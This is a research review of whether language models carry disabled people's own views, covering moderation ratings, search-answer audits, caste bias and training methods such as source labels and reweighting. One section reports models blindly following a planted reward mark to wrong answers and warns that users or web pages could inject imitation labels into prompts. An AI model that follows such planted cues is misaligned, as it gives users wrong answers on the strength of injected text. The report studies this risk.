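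### Judging what is offensive

Models also judge what people write about disability, for example when a website uses one to moderate comments. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025) compared these judgements with disabled people's. The researchers collected 175 ableist comments and 25 harmless ones, mostly from social media. Four models, 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people rated each comment from 1 to 10 for ableism and for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. The table gives the average ratings.

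| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |

Three of the models rated toxicity significantly lower than disabled people did, and Llama's ratings were about the same as theirs. The ableism ratings showed no common pattern. Gemini's were closer to those of non-disabled people, GPT-4's and Llama's were close to those of disabled people, and Claude's were the highest of all. If all the models had learned non-disabled people's view of disability, with no other influence on their ratings, they should have erred in the same direction.

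Models and disabled people also disagreed about particular comments in ways that the averages don't show. Disabled people rated the toxicity of "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" at 9.67, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. Another comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated its ableism at 1.33, but Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A moderation system that relied on the models' ratings could remove a disabled person's complaint about a slur and leave up a supposed compliment that disabled people find insulting.

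The comparison slightly favours disabled people's judgement, because the researchers found many of the comments by searching for posts that had called them offensive or ableist. The human raters, unlike the models, also received definitions of toxicity and ableism.

Another 40 disabled people read the models' explanations and liked that they were short and identified common forms of prejudice, but many found them generic, clinical or condescending. When someone told a person with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, that they would not succeed in science, GPT-4 wrote that the comment discouraged them and reinforced stereotypes. A participant pointed out that plenty of people with dyscalculia succeed in science, and that the useful question was what support they needed. The participants' remarks show that at least some knew a machine had written the explanations, which may have made their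 judgments harsher. Still, first-hand knowledge supplies the kind of detail the explanations lacked, and a model can get the rating right without it.

### How first-person accounts disappear from search answers

A search assistant that retrieves real posts should have less need to invent a disabled person's voice. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited one such system, Reddit Answers, which combines Reddit discussions into a single answer. They wrote 10,000 questions based on real posts in 20 advice and support forums, on subjects such as money, mental health and medical problems, and submitted each one three times. They then compared the comments the system used with the others in the same discussions.

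Popularity mattered most in whether a comment was selected. The typical selected comment had a higher score, based on users' votes, than 91% of the comments in its discussion, compared with 45% for the typical comment left out. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of the total but 0.5% of those selected. An insider's view would therefore rarely appear in the answer if it was unpopular in the discussion.

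Selection also varied with style. The researchers measured how personal a comment was by its use of "I" and other personal pronouns, the past tense, and words for feelings and perceptions. A comment one standard deviation more personal than another had 21% lower odds of selection, and one that was one standard deviation more formal had 49% higher odds. Reddit users' votes also favor formal comments over personal ones, which accounts for part of the difference. After the researchers adjusted for votes, position and timing, personal comments still had 14% lower odds. These are correlations, and personal comments may sometimes answer the question less directly, which could explain some of the remaining gap. The pattern resembles the advantage that formal writing had over informal writing when models learned from conflicting biographies.

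Retrieval can also put small groups at a disadvantage. For questions from the smaller forums, about two-thirds of the retrieved posts came from larger ones, and these usually matched the question less well than the original post did. The audit did not include forums for people with a particular disability. If the pattern holds there, the answer to a question from a small rare-disease forum could consist largely of what people in larger, more general forums think about the disease.

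The system then rewrites what it has selected. First-person singular words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but only 0.06% of those in the answers.

Some of the loss of "I" is just grammar, since a summary of ten people's comments can't be written in the first person. It can still keep the attribution with a phrase like "several people who use a ventilator said". Reddit Answers also quotes some comments and links to them, so readers can find the speaker. The loss matters when nothing replaces the "I". If "I changed my mask and finally slept through the night" becomes "changing the mask improves sleep", the reader can't tell that the advice rests on one person's experience and not on a trial or a doctor's opinion. This can make weak evidence look strong, but it can also weaken good evidence when the subject is how a life feels, because the main reason to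 believe the speakers is that they have lived it.

Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of the questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 with web search. First-person words made up 0.3% and 0.9% of their answers, respectively. The models seldom found personal accounts, so these low rates are not evidence that they rewrote such accounts. Across all the tests, only 18 of the 4,932 sources they cited were on Reddit. Official and medical sites such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Britain's National Health Service and the Mayo Clinic were much more common. When the models could choose whether to search, GPT-5 did so for 20% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini for 3.6%. A disabled person's forum post could therefore have no influence on an answer because the assistant never retrieved it.

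### When the dominant group takes over

The disability audits compare models with people, but they do not count how often each view appears in the training text. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing frequency by using census figures. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, and recorded the religion or caste of the families.

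When the prompt simply asked for a story, the stories over-represented Hindus in all four states. They also over-represented the "General" castes, which the Indian government does not list as disadvantaged. In stories about births, these castes' share was 34 to 54 percentage points above their share of the state's population. Asking for "another" or "a different" story, with the earlier stories in the prompt, sometimes brought the castes close to their true shares and sometimes over-corrected, but Hindus remained over-represented in three of the four states.

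Seth and colleagues suggest that the model works on a "winner-take-all" basis, turning a small lead in the training text into near-total dominance in the output. Choosing the most likely word each time would have this effect. Their case is strongest for religion. Muslims make up about 14% of India's population, and there is plenty of text about them online, yet they hardly appeared in the stories.

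The General castes make up only about a third of India's population, so a model that followed population shares would not have put them first. But the census doesn't measure how much text each group wrote or appears in. The General castes may have written, or been the subject of, most of the text about Indian weddings. If they account for 80% of that text, a model that puts them in 80% of its stories is only matching frequencies. Their social prestige could also have given them extra influence. Census data can't distinguish these explanations, and Seth and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked good information about the training data.

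Population surveys of disability have the same limitation, because they do not show how much of the text disabled people wrote.

The wedding stories also show that stories can look inclusive without being accurate. Marriages between castes were far more common in them than in real life, often with a theme of acceptance. They were about as frequent as they would be if the bride's and groom's castes were chosen independently, so the model may have been filling in labels without much knowledge of how families arrange marriages. It also invented caste names, most often in the stories from Odisha, where 18.2% were not real. Asking for more disabled characters could likewise produce characters with the right labels but unrealistic lives.

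### Why an audit cannot identify the cause

An audit examines only the finished model, and different combinations of training text, pretraining and fine-tuning can produce the same answers.

Fine-tuning can be represented very simply as a factor k that multiplies the odds of a positive answer:

odds after fine-tuning = k × odds before fine-tuning.

If an audit finds that 97% of a model's posts in a disabled person's voice are positive, the odds of a positive post are 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. The table shows how large k must have been for different starting points.

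| Positive posts before fine-tuning | Factor k needed to reach 97% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 291 |
| 47% | 36 |
| 90% | 3.6 |
| 97% | 1 (no effect) |

The audit would give the same result in every row, although the causes differ. In the first row, the pretrained model's portrayals are as negative as those of the emergency staff who imagined life with a spinal cord injury, and fine-tuning has hidden almost all of that negativity. In the second, the pretrained model's share of positive portrayals is roughly the share of positive posts in the Reddit forums. In the last, the training text was already full of inspiring stories, and fine-tuning changed nothing.

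If fine-tuning has covered up a gloomy default portrayal of disabled people, a new kind of prompt or further training might bring it back. If the inspiring stories were already in the training text, changing the fine-tuning may do little good, and the developer would need to train on different text.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to put the same questions to a model before and after fine-tuning. The developers of some open models publish both versions. The comparison is difficult because a pretrained model continues text and may not follow an instruction to speak as a blind person. Researchers might have to give both versions the opening of a forum post instead, but that opening would itself suggest a kind of writer.

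Such a comparison would isolate the effect of fine-tuning but not the effect of frequency. A pretrained model can depart from the frequencies in its training text, for instance because a view is too rare to learn or because formal writing has an advantage. Researchers would also have to count how often each view occurs in the training text and how many of the documents were written by insiders, and most pages do not include that information about the writer.

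## Labelling training documents with their source

Before training, a developer could attach a provenance tag to each document, a label giving its source or author. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, random tags that correlated with accuracy had a small effect on what models absorbed. Other researchers have used meaningful labels, mostly web addresses, and their results suggest what a label for insider testimony could and could not do.

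### How a provenance tag works

The label goes in front of the document, so the model reads it before predicting any of the text. If m is the label, the loss for a document becomes

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | m, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

In most versions, only the document's own words count towards the loss, so the model does not have to predict the label. It lowers the loss by learning what each kind of source tends to say. For example, it learns to predict a sober biography of Apple's Tim Cook after an encyclopedia's web address, and a joke about his surname after a humour site's.

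A model trained only on labelled text performs worse on prompts without labels, and ordinary users do not write labels. Developers therefore include some unlabelled text in training, often in a final phase.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report for a large open model of the same name, describes training on documents labelled by content type, language, domain and source. The content types include "book" and "web", so a blind woman's memoir and a sighted novelist's story about a blind woman would both be labelled "book".

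### Two earlier experiments

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a label helps a model remember a small body of useful text. They trained models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the training text described people whose facts each appeared 100 times. The other seven-eighths, the "junk", described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared at most once. The junk cut the models' capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the junk cut that capacity by only a factor of two.

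The token marked documents containing useful facts, which here meant facts that recurred, but nobody told the models what the token meant. An insider label could similarly help a model retain details of life with a rare disease, but only if several documents repeat those details. When the other seven-eighths of the text was repetitive junk about just 1,000 people, the models learned the useful facts as well as they did without junk. Outsiders' stock phrases about disability may therefore take up little of a model's capacity.

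In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) labelled training documents so that a model could name the document behind an answer. They gave each of 100,000 documents about invented people an identifier, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on them, and fine-tuned it to answer questions and cite its source. Repeating the identifier after every sentence gave the best results. On documents it had not practised citing, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly, and its first choice of source was right for 47.3% of those correct answers.

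With reliable citations, a reader could see whether a claim about life after an injury came from patients or clinicians. A model that names the wrong document half the time is too unreliable for this. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by labelling only sources already known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia, but then the model would not learn to cite patients' forums.

Placing the identifier only at the start of each document made the answers worse, perhaps because the model came to expect an identifier whenever it recalled a fact.

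### Real and scrambled web addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, dealt with this dependence by removing the labels for the last 10% of training. For the first 90%, their method, MeCo, puts the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. Without labels, the same model averaged 55.7% on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo used a third less data for the same result. The one-point gain is small and the researchers ran each experiment only once, but they also found gains at three other model sizes and with two other collections of web text. When they kept the labels until the end of training, the average on unlabelled questions fell to 50.3%.

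Gao and colleagues then replaced every web address with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average was again 56.7%, so the prestige of familiar names cannot explain the gain. The label seems to help mainly by showing the model which documents belong together. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked almost as well, at 56.6%.

An insider label could therefore be useful in training without sounding authoritative, but its meaning could still matter when someone uses it afterwards. The researchers put web addresses before test questions and found that www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, raised accuracy on a common-sense test from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Invented addresses such as www.factquizmaster.com also helped on average, presumably because the model recognised the words in them. A plain-language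 label, such as "written by a person with ALS", might likewise work in combinations that never occurred in training.

### Which labels help

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several kinds of label using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They labelled 90% of the text and mixed in the unlabelled 10% throughout training instead of saving it for the end. With full web addresses as labels, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Broad quality scores and topic labels brought no such gain.

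The advantage appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 46.9% and the standard model 46.7%. The researchers also tried MeCo's schedule but did not reproduce its gain, possibly because they used different training text, models and testing software.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that quality and topic labels do help if they are detailed enough. The table shows average scores on nine tests with five worked examples.

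| Label before each document | Possible values | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| Coarse quality score | 3 | 46.6% |
| Fine quality score | About 25 | 47.3% |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 576 | 46.7% |
| Topic and format in a model's own words | Unlimited | 47.3% |
| Full web address | Unlimited | 47.7% |

The fine-grained quality scores saved as much training as web addresses did. Training on 60 billion tokens with the scores matched training on 100 billion without them. Using both together gave no further benefit by the end of training.

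A label that only separates insiders from outsiders has two values, fewer than any label in the table, so it would probably not speed up training. It could still be useful for steering the model. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the broad topic labels did not improve scores on unlabelled questions, but adding a suitable label to each test raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.5%.

Web addresses may already provide some of the information an insider label would, since a patients' forum and a hospital's advice pages have different addresses. In *Beyond URLs*, training with addresses made it easier to tell from a model's internal activity which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article. But that is evidence about writing style, which doesn't reliably identify patients, because a nurse can write in the style of one.

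### Short questions without a label

Labelling training documents can make a model worse at inferring what kind of text it is reading when no label is present. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) showed this with artificial languages. The researchers defined 32 possible grammars through five choices, each between two sets of rules. During training, half of the sequences came with a label that revealed some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether its continuation was grammatical.

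| Choices the label revealed | Prompt of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Detailed labels ruined performance on five-token prompts, but the difference mostly disappeared with longer ones. Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a weighted average, much like the one for text by several kinds of speaker:

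p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) · p(j | x),

where x is the prompt, y the continuation and j the label. Labelled training gives the model practice at continuing a text when it knows the label. It gives less practice at guessing the label from the text, because in half the sequences there is nothing to guess. A long prompt makes the guess easy and a short one does not. The models' average loss on unlabelled text was almost identical, so a developer who watched only the loss would miss the problem.

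The effect could be much smaller in a commercial model, because real language contains more clues than these grammars and the experiment had no final phase without labels. But people often ask short questions, which contain few clues. In the thousand-document example, a single phrase typical of insiders raised the probability of "good" from 10.8% to 46%. A model that had become worse at detecting such clues would give a probability closer to 10.8%.

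### Retrievable views and default views

Suppose a developer correctly labels all 1,000 documents in that example as insider or outsider text, then finishes training on the same documents without labels. If a prompt begins with the insider label, an ideal model gives "good" a probability of 90%. Without a label, the model still gives it 10.8%, as before, so labelling lets users retrieve the insiders' view but doesn't change the default.

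That is still better than asking a model to speak as a disabled person, which can lead it to draw on outsiders' writing instead. Labelling documents by author would also cover text by blind people that doesn't mention their sight.

The closest test of this difference concerns countries. The school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, and a model may have learned both facts but still give everyone the American answer. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with and without labels for the web address, country and continent. They asked the models 1,700 questions whose answers differ between two countries, and counted how often a model's preference switched correctly when the country in the prompt changed.

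| Where the labels appeared | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 0% |
| Training only | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt only | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| Training and prompt | 7.8% | 24.1% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the two prompts were identical without a label. An unlabelled question about disability also gives the model no cue to switch, however well it has learned both accounts. Most of the switching came from the label in the prompt, and labels in training added only 1.7 and 2.8 percentage points. Even the best model switched correctly in under a quarter of cases, so the 90% for an ideal model is optimistic.

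Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models without any text from one continent. These models were worse at predicting that continent's news, with or without source labels. Likewise, an insider label cannot make up for insider testimony that nobody has written.

Labelling only the insiders could reduce their influence on unlabelled questions. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered about 60% of new questions in Spanish. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each Spanish example answered in Spanish only when the instruction was present.

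In the thousand-document corpus, a model that saw insider documents only with labels would learn that unlabelled text comes from outsiders, and "good" would fall from 10.8% to 10%. The drop would be much larger with 500 documents from each group, from 50% to 10%. Including insiders' documents in the final unlabelled phase should prevent this. The effect may also be weaker for a label that doesn't describe the content, since Tan and colleagues found in another experiment that an instruction suppressed a behaviour only if it described that behaviour.

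### Deciding when to use the label

Letting users choose which label to request would help those who already know that insiders and outsiders disagree. But someone injured last week is unlikely to know which one to choose, even though they may need the insiders' view most.

A developer could instead add a label to every prompt. In the system described in *Introspective X Training* (2026), the prompt includes a description of high-quality output. This works when people agree on what is good. On disability, whoever graded the training documents would in effect have chosen between the perspectives. If the graders preferred formal medical prose, asking for high quality would bring back the outsiders' view.

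Choosing the label by the subject of the question fits the evidence about testimony better. The system could use the insider label for questions about daily life and a clinical label for questions about survival rates. But many people would ask about both at once, and another model would have to classify the questions.

The strength of the label is also adjustable. Fan and colleagues compare the model's scores for each possible next token with and without the label, and multiply the difference by a factor γ:

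score = unlabelled score + γ · (labelled score − unlabelled score).

Applied to the thousand-document example, this gives the following probabilities.

| γ | Probability of "good" |
|---|---|
| 0 (no label) | 10.8% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 1 (ordinary label) | 90% |
| 1.5 | 98.7% |

The researchers mostly used 1.5 to strengthen the steering. Here, that would exaggerate the insiders' view by removing almost all accounts from the tenth of insiders who describe a poor quality of life.

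When the groups disagree on a question, a better method is to generate an answer under each label and present both, saying who holds which view. This takes more computation, but it shows users the disagreement, and the developer doesn't have to choose a side.

### Who would assign the labels?

People could not read billions of documents, so software would have to do most of the labelling. When insiders are rare, even a small error rate can make the insider label unreliable. Suppose a program correctly labels nine of the ten insider documents but also mislabels a small share of the 990 outsider documents at random. The mislabelled outsider documents could outnumber the nine correctly labelled insider ones.

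| Outsider documents labelled "insider" | Real insiders' share of the label | "Good" after the label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 22% |
| 1% | 48% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 82% |

Even if a program labels 95% of outsider documents correctly, most of the documents it labels "insider" would come from outsiders. Its mistakes would probably also be systematic. For example, it might mislabel first-person novels, or the cheerful posts that language models write as disabled characters.

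Some people would also falsely claim to be insiders, and they would have more to gain from doing so the more a model relied on the label. A company selling a treatment could pose as a grateful patient, and a campaigner against the treatment could pose as an unhappy one.

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) found that this reliance can become almost total. They fine-tuned models from three families on multiple-choice questions in which the mark "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the mark to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Without the mark, the models still answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Telling two of the models to ignore the mark did not help. The nonsense word "Florp" had the same effect as "Reward".

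Less reliable marks had much less influence. On a different set of questions, a model followed a misplaced mark 95% of the time if marks had always been right in training, but only 5% if they had been right in half the cases. The figures may not apply to insider labels, which would describe whole documents rather than point to answers. But they suggest that developers should stop users and web pages from inserting imitation labels into a prompt.

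Checking writers' claims to be disabled would create a privacy problem. Asking for medical evidence would exclude many writers and create a register of disabled people. Software that infers disability from someone's posts could expose a condition they have never disclosed. Labelling a whole forum reveals less about individuals, but it would mislabel posts by relatives and clinicians. Letting writers choose the label when they publish would respect their wishes but miss nearly everything already online.

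Many documents also contain statements from more than one source, as Albrecht and Devlieger's article does. Labelling each passage separately would handle this better, but when Khalifa and colleagues repeated an identifier after every sentence, the training text grew by about 80% and the model became worse at predicting ordinary text.

The label would also need to name the condition and, for some questions, give a date, because first-hand knowledge depends on both. Each added detail leaves fewer documents under each label, and a label for a rare disease might have only one or two.

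### Labels for first-hand accounts

No published study appears to have trained a language model on documents labelled as first-hand and then tested whose view the model gave. Some researchers have built tools that could help produce such labels.

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, labelled about 13 million short passages from Dolma, an open collection of training text. They found that narrative features vary so much within a source that decisions about whole sources are too coarse, which is a further reason to label passages and not just websites. One of their measures, focalization, rates from 1 to 5 how far a passage presents events from a particular character's perspective. But focalization does not show who is speaking, so a novelist's imagined account of waking up paralysed could score as high as an account by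 someone who has done so.

*M-SENSE* (2023) came closer to addressing the writer's experience. Crowd workers read about 3,000 blog and Reddit posts and judged whether each was a true story about the writer's own life. The researchers used these judgements to train a program that identifies personal stories, not to label text for a language model. The workers could not check whether the stories were true, and the categories did not record whether the writer had a particular condition. A parent's story about a disabled child would therefore count as a personal story, although it is outsider commentary on the disability.

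## Giving insider accounts more weight in training and retrieval

A provenance tag lets users call up the insiders' view but leaves the default answer as it was. Reweighting changes the default itself, because it makes some documents count for more in training. The developer either shows those documents to the model more often or multiplies their contribution to the loss:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · Lᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the loss on document i and wᵢ is its weight. On average, a document with a weight of 3 influences the model as much as three copies would.

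### How much weight it takes

In the thousand-document corpus, 99 of the 990 outsider documents and nine of the ten insider documents say "good". If each insider document counts w times and the context gives no clue about the speaker, the ideal model's probability of "good" is

P(good) = (99 + 9w) / (990 + 10w).

| Weight of each insider document (w) | Insiders' share of the weighted text | Probability of "good" | Change if one insider said "poor" instead (points) |
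|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10.8% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5% | 13.8% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 17% | 23.4% | 1.7 |
| 99 | 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 834 | 89% | 81.5% | 8.9 |

The probability reaches one half only at w = 99, where the two groups have equal total weight. The last row gives insiders the same 89% share as in the example with shared errors. No weight can raise the probability above 90%, because a tenth of the insiders say "poor".

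These weights are large because insiders wrote only 1% of the text in the example. If they wrote 5%, a weight of 19 would bring the probability to one half, and if they wrote 20%, a weight of 4 would. Developers would need to know the real share to choose a weight, and nobody has measured it.

A developer could get the same balance by deleting 980 of the outsider documents at random. That avoids repetition but discards their information on survival rates, infections and equipment.

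### Ten writers, repeated

At a weight of 99, each insider has as much influence as 99 outsiders. One more unhappy writer among the ten insiders would lower the default by five percentage points. Survey statisticians measure this fragility with the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is the number of equally weighted documents that would give an equally stable average. Here, the weighting reduces it from 1,000 to about 40. If the insiders who write are unrepresentative of insiders in general, the weights also magnify that bias.

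Repetition has diminishing returns as well. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, measured them in more than 2,000 training runs. They mixed a small body of text, such as German web pages, with an abundant supply of other text, and trained models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. The number of repetitions is

r = h · D / U,

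where D is the total amount of training text, h is the share that comes from the scarce source, and U is the amount of different text in that source. The best r for predicting new German text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. With more repetition than the model could tolerate, it overfitted: it learned the particular documents so closely that it became worse at predicting others like them. When developers repeat a whole corpus, the usual rule of thumb is only about four passes. Sedova and colleagues attribute the higher tolerance to the fresh text in the rest of the mixture.

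They estimate that r passes through a source are worth as much as

1 + r₁ · (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

passes through entirely new text, where r₁ depends on the setting. If r₁ were 15, five passes would be worth 4.5 and 20 passes would be worth about 12, but 99 passes would be worth only 16. Repeating ten insiders' documents 99 times would then teach the model about as much as 160 different documents, before any harm from overfitting.

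Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found stricter limits on repetition. The best number of repetitions was about five for mathematics and smaller for Wikipedia, computer code and medical text. The amount of distinct text in a source hardly affected this number, but it was lower for sources that were harder to predict. Personal accounts are probably hard to predict, since people's lives and ways of writing differ, so the best number for them may be at the low end.

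Sedova and colleagues found that larger models overfit sooner. Li and Gu's team also found that larger models tolerated less repetition when it held the amount of training text fixed. When it increased the text in proportion to the model's size, as developers usually do, larger models tolerated slightly more. Neither study supports repeating text anything close to 99 times.

A small trial can hide the problem because, as *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out, the number of repetitions grows with the training budget even if the mixture stays the same. If a trial passes through the insider documents twice, a full run with 50 times as much text in the same proportions would pass through them 100 times.

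A better remedy is to collect accounts from more insiders. In one experiment by Sedova and colleagues, the scarce source was the web text that a quality filter rated highest. By the end of training, a model that used the top 10% of the text had a loss of 2.33 on high-quality text, compared with 2.80 for a model that repeated only the top 1%. For disability, widening the source would mean adding interviews, court testimony and written survey answers. Including writing by relatives and clinicians would also add text, but it would bring back outsider commentary.

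Some repetition may still be worthwhile, because a model can learn almost nothing from a source whose share of the training text is below a threshold, and a modest weight could lift insider testimony above it. These studies measure how well a model predicts unseen documents, not how it divides probability between two claims. A model trained on heavily weighted insider testimony might therefore answer "good" half the time, as the formula predicts, and still have learned little about insiders' lives beyond what the ten writers said.

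### Memorising a document and believing it

Developers already reweight real corpora, though much less strongly. The Pile, an open training collection made from 22 datasets, includes up to three copies of sources its creators considered high in quality, such as Wikipedia. In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this repetition made a model memorise the documents. The Pile's creators had randomly held some documents out of training, so Wei and colleagues could compare documents included up to three times with similar documents that were left out.

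The experiments used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a model trained on the Pile, and up to 1,000 documents from each dataset. One measure was whether the model, given 40 tokens of a passage, could correctly produce the next ten. On this and three other measures, the differences between the two groups were small compared with the differences between datasets. Including a document, even three times, had almost no effect on how well the model memorised it.

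The amount of similar text elsewhere in the corpus was a better guide to the model's loss. Wei and colleagues estimated that removing any one of most datasets would barely change the loss on that dataset, because others contained similar passages. The exceptions included collections of court opinions and medical papers, which had little in common with the other datasets. That estimate rests on correlations across 22 datasets. If it holds more widely, other text would support an insider's account of a common experience, while an account of a rare disease would depend on the few documents like it.

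Despite this result, a weight of 3 may still affect a model's views, because memorisation differs from belief. Memorisation is the ability to reproduce a document's words, while belief here means giving a claim a high probability however the question is worded and reasoning from it on related subjects. A model can recite a slogan that it treats as false, and it can adopt a claim from thousands of documents without being able to recite any of them. In the thousand-document example, a weight of 3 raises "good" from 10.8% to 12.4%, and a test of whether the model can quote the ten insiders would not detect that change.

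### Would an automatic method choose insiders?

Some developers let an algorithm set the weights. *DoReMi* (2023) describes one that made training on the Pile 2.6 times faster. It trains a reference model and then a small proxy model, and raises the weight of each source on which the proxy's loss is well above the reference model's, a gap called excess loss. An explanation from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, also titled *DoReMi* (2023), interprets a high excess loss as room for improvement. A low one may mean that the proxy has already learned the source or that the source is noisy and no model could learn it.

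Whether this would help insiders depends on the reference model. If the only word to predict is "good" or "poor", with no clue about the speaker, a reference model trained on the original thousand documents gives "good" a probability of 10.8%. It therefore predicts outsiders well, with a loss of 0.47 bits, and insiders badly, with a loss of 2.91 bits. A proxy that also gives 10.8% has zero excess loss on both groups, so the method would leave the weights alone. If the reference model had learned from both groups equally, it would give "good" 50%, and the method would raise the insiders' weight until the proxy did the same. Someone must therefore decide how to balance the groups before the algorithm starts.

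Group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group the model predicts worst, without using a reference model. In this example, it also leads to 50%. But this fails if each document makes the speaker clear, because the model can then predict both groups equally well and neither needs extra weight. The model could still answer "poor" to a question that doesn't indicate a speaker.

Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, report that group-robust training fails when a network is large enough to fit all its training data perfectly. The training loss then falls to nearly zero for every group, even though the model still does badly on new examples from some groups. For example, a model that had memorised ten insider memoirs would appear, from its training loss, to understand insiders. Stopping training early, or penalising large parameters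 more heavily, raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in one language task and two image tasks.

Both methods also need someone to define the groups. *TANDEM* (2026) describes a newer algorithm that raised the shares of small sources such as books, Wikipedia and scientific papers to between 1.8 and 4.1 times their original size. Its categories are types of publication, which do not separate insiders from outsiders. Even with better categories, loss is ambiguous. *DomainPilot* (2026) says that new information, noise, a difficult subject, and the unstable measurements that short texts produce can all raise it. A patient's forum post could have a high loss for any of these reasons.

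Developers could also weight people's preferences between answers by group. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of such methods, reports that one of them narrowed the gap in preference loss between the best-served and worst-served demographic groups by 34%, with no fall in average performance. Weighting preferences is closer to what insiders need because it affects the answers users receive, but it would help only if the developer recorded which conditions the raters had.

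### Learning from first-person reactions

A model may learn more from insider accounts than the insiders say outright. A wheelchair user who complains about a broken lift and then describes the concert upstairs has said something about their life without rating it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up such unstated beliefs.

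Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, for each of six beliefs: that the speaker is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers fine-tuned ten open-weight models on one belief at a time and gave them a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six possible replies to each situation. They examined the answers to kinds of questions the training had not covered, such as how the speaker would cope or why an event had happened. Before training, the models chose the reply matching a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. Training raised this by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

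The size of the effect depended on how the researchers presented the sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in the model's own thought record, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The thought record was in the first person but had less effect than the reports of Sam's thoughts, so the word "I" does not explain the difference. The effect seems to be larger when the model produces the sentences as its own side of a conversation. A memoir in a pretraining corpus is in the first person but is not a reply by the model, so its effect could be weaker than the headline figures.

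A belief about oneself, such as "I am capable," is also different from a belief about a group one may not belong to, such as "most people with a spinal cord injury have good lives." A confident person can hold the first belief and still expect paralysis to be unbearable, as many of the emergency staff in the 1994 survey may have done. The questionnaire given to the model did not mention disability, and "belief" here means only a consistent pattern in the model's choices.

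One result suggests that the training could also change how models judge people other than the speaker. The models' judgements about Jordan, who appeared nowhere in the training text, changed about as much as their judgements about themselves. But the models were asked whether Jordan was capable or lovable, not what Jordan's life was like with a particular condition. To find out whether the effect extends to disability, researchers could train a model on disabled people's reactions to ordinary events and then ask it how a stranger with the same condition is likely to be doing.

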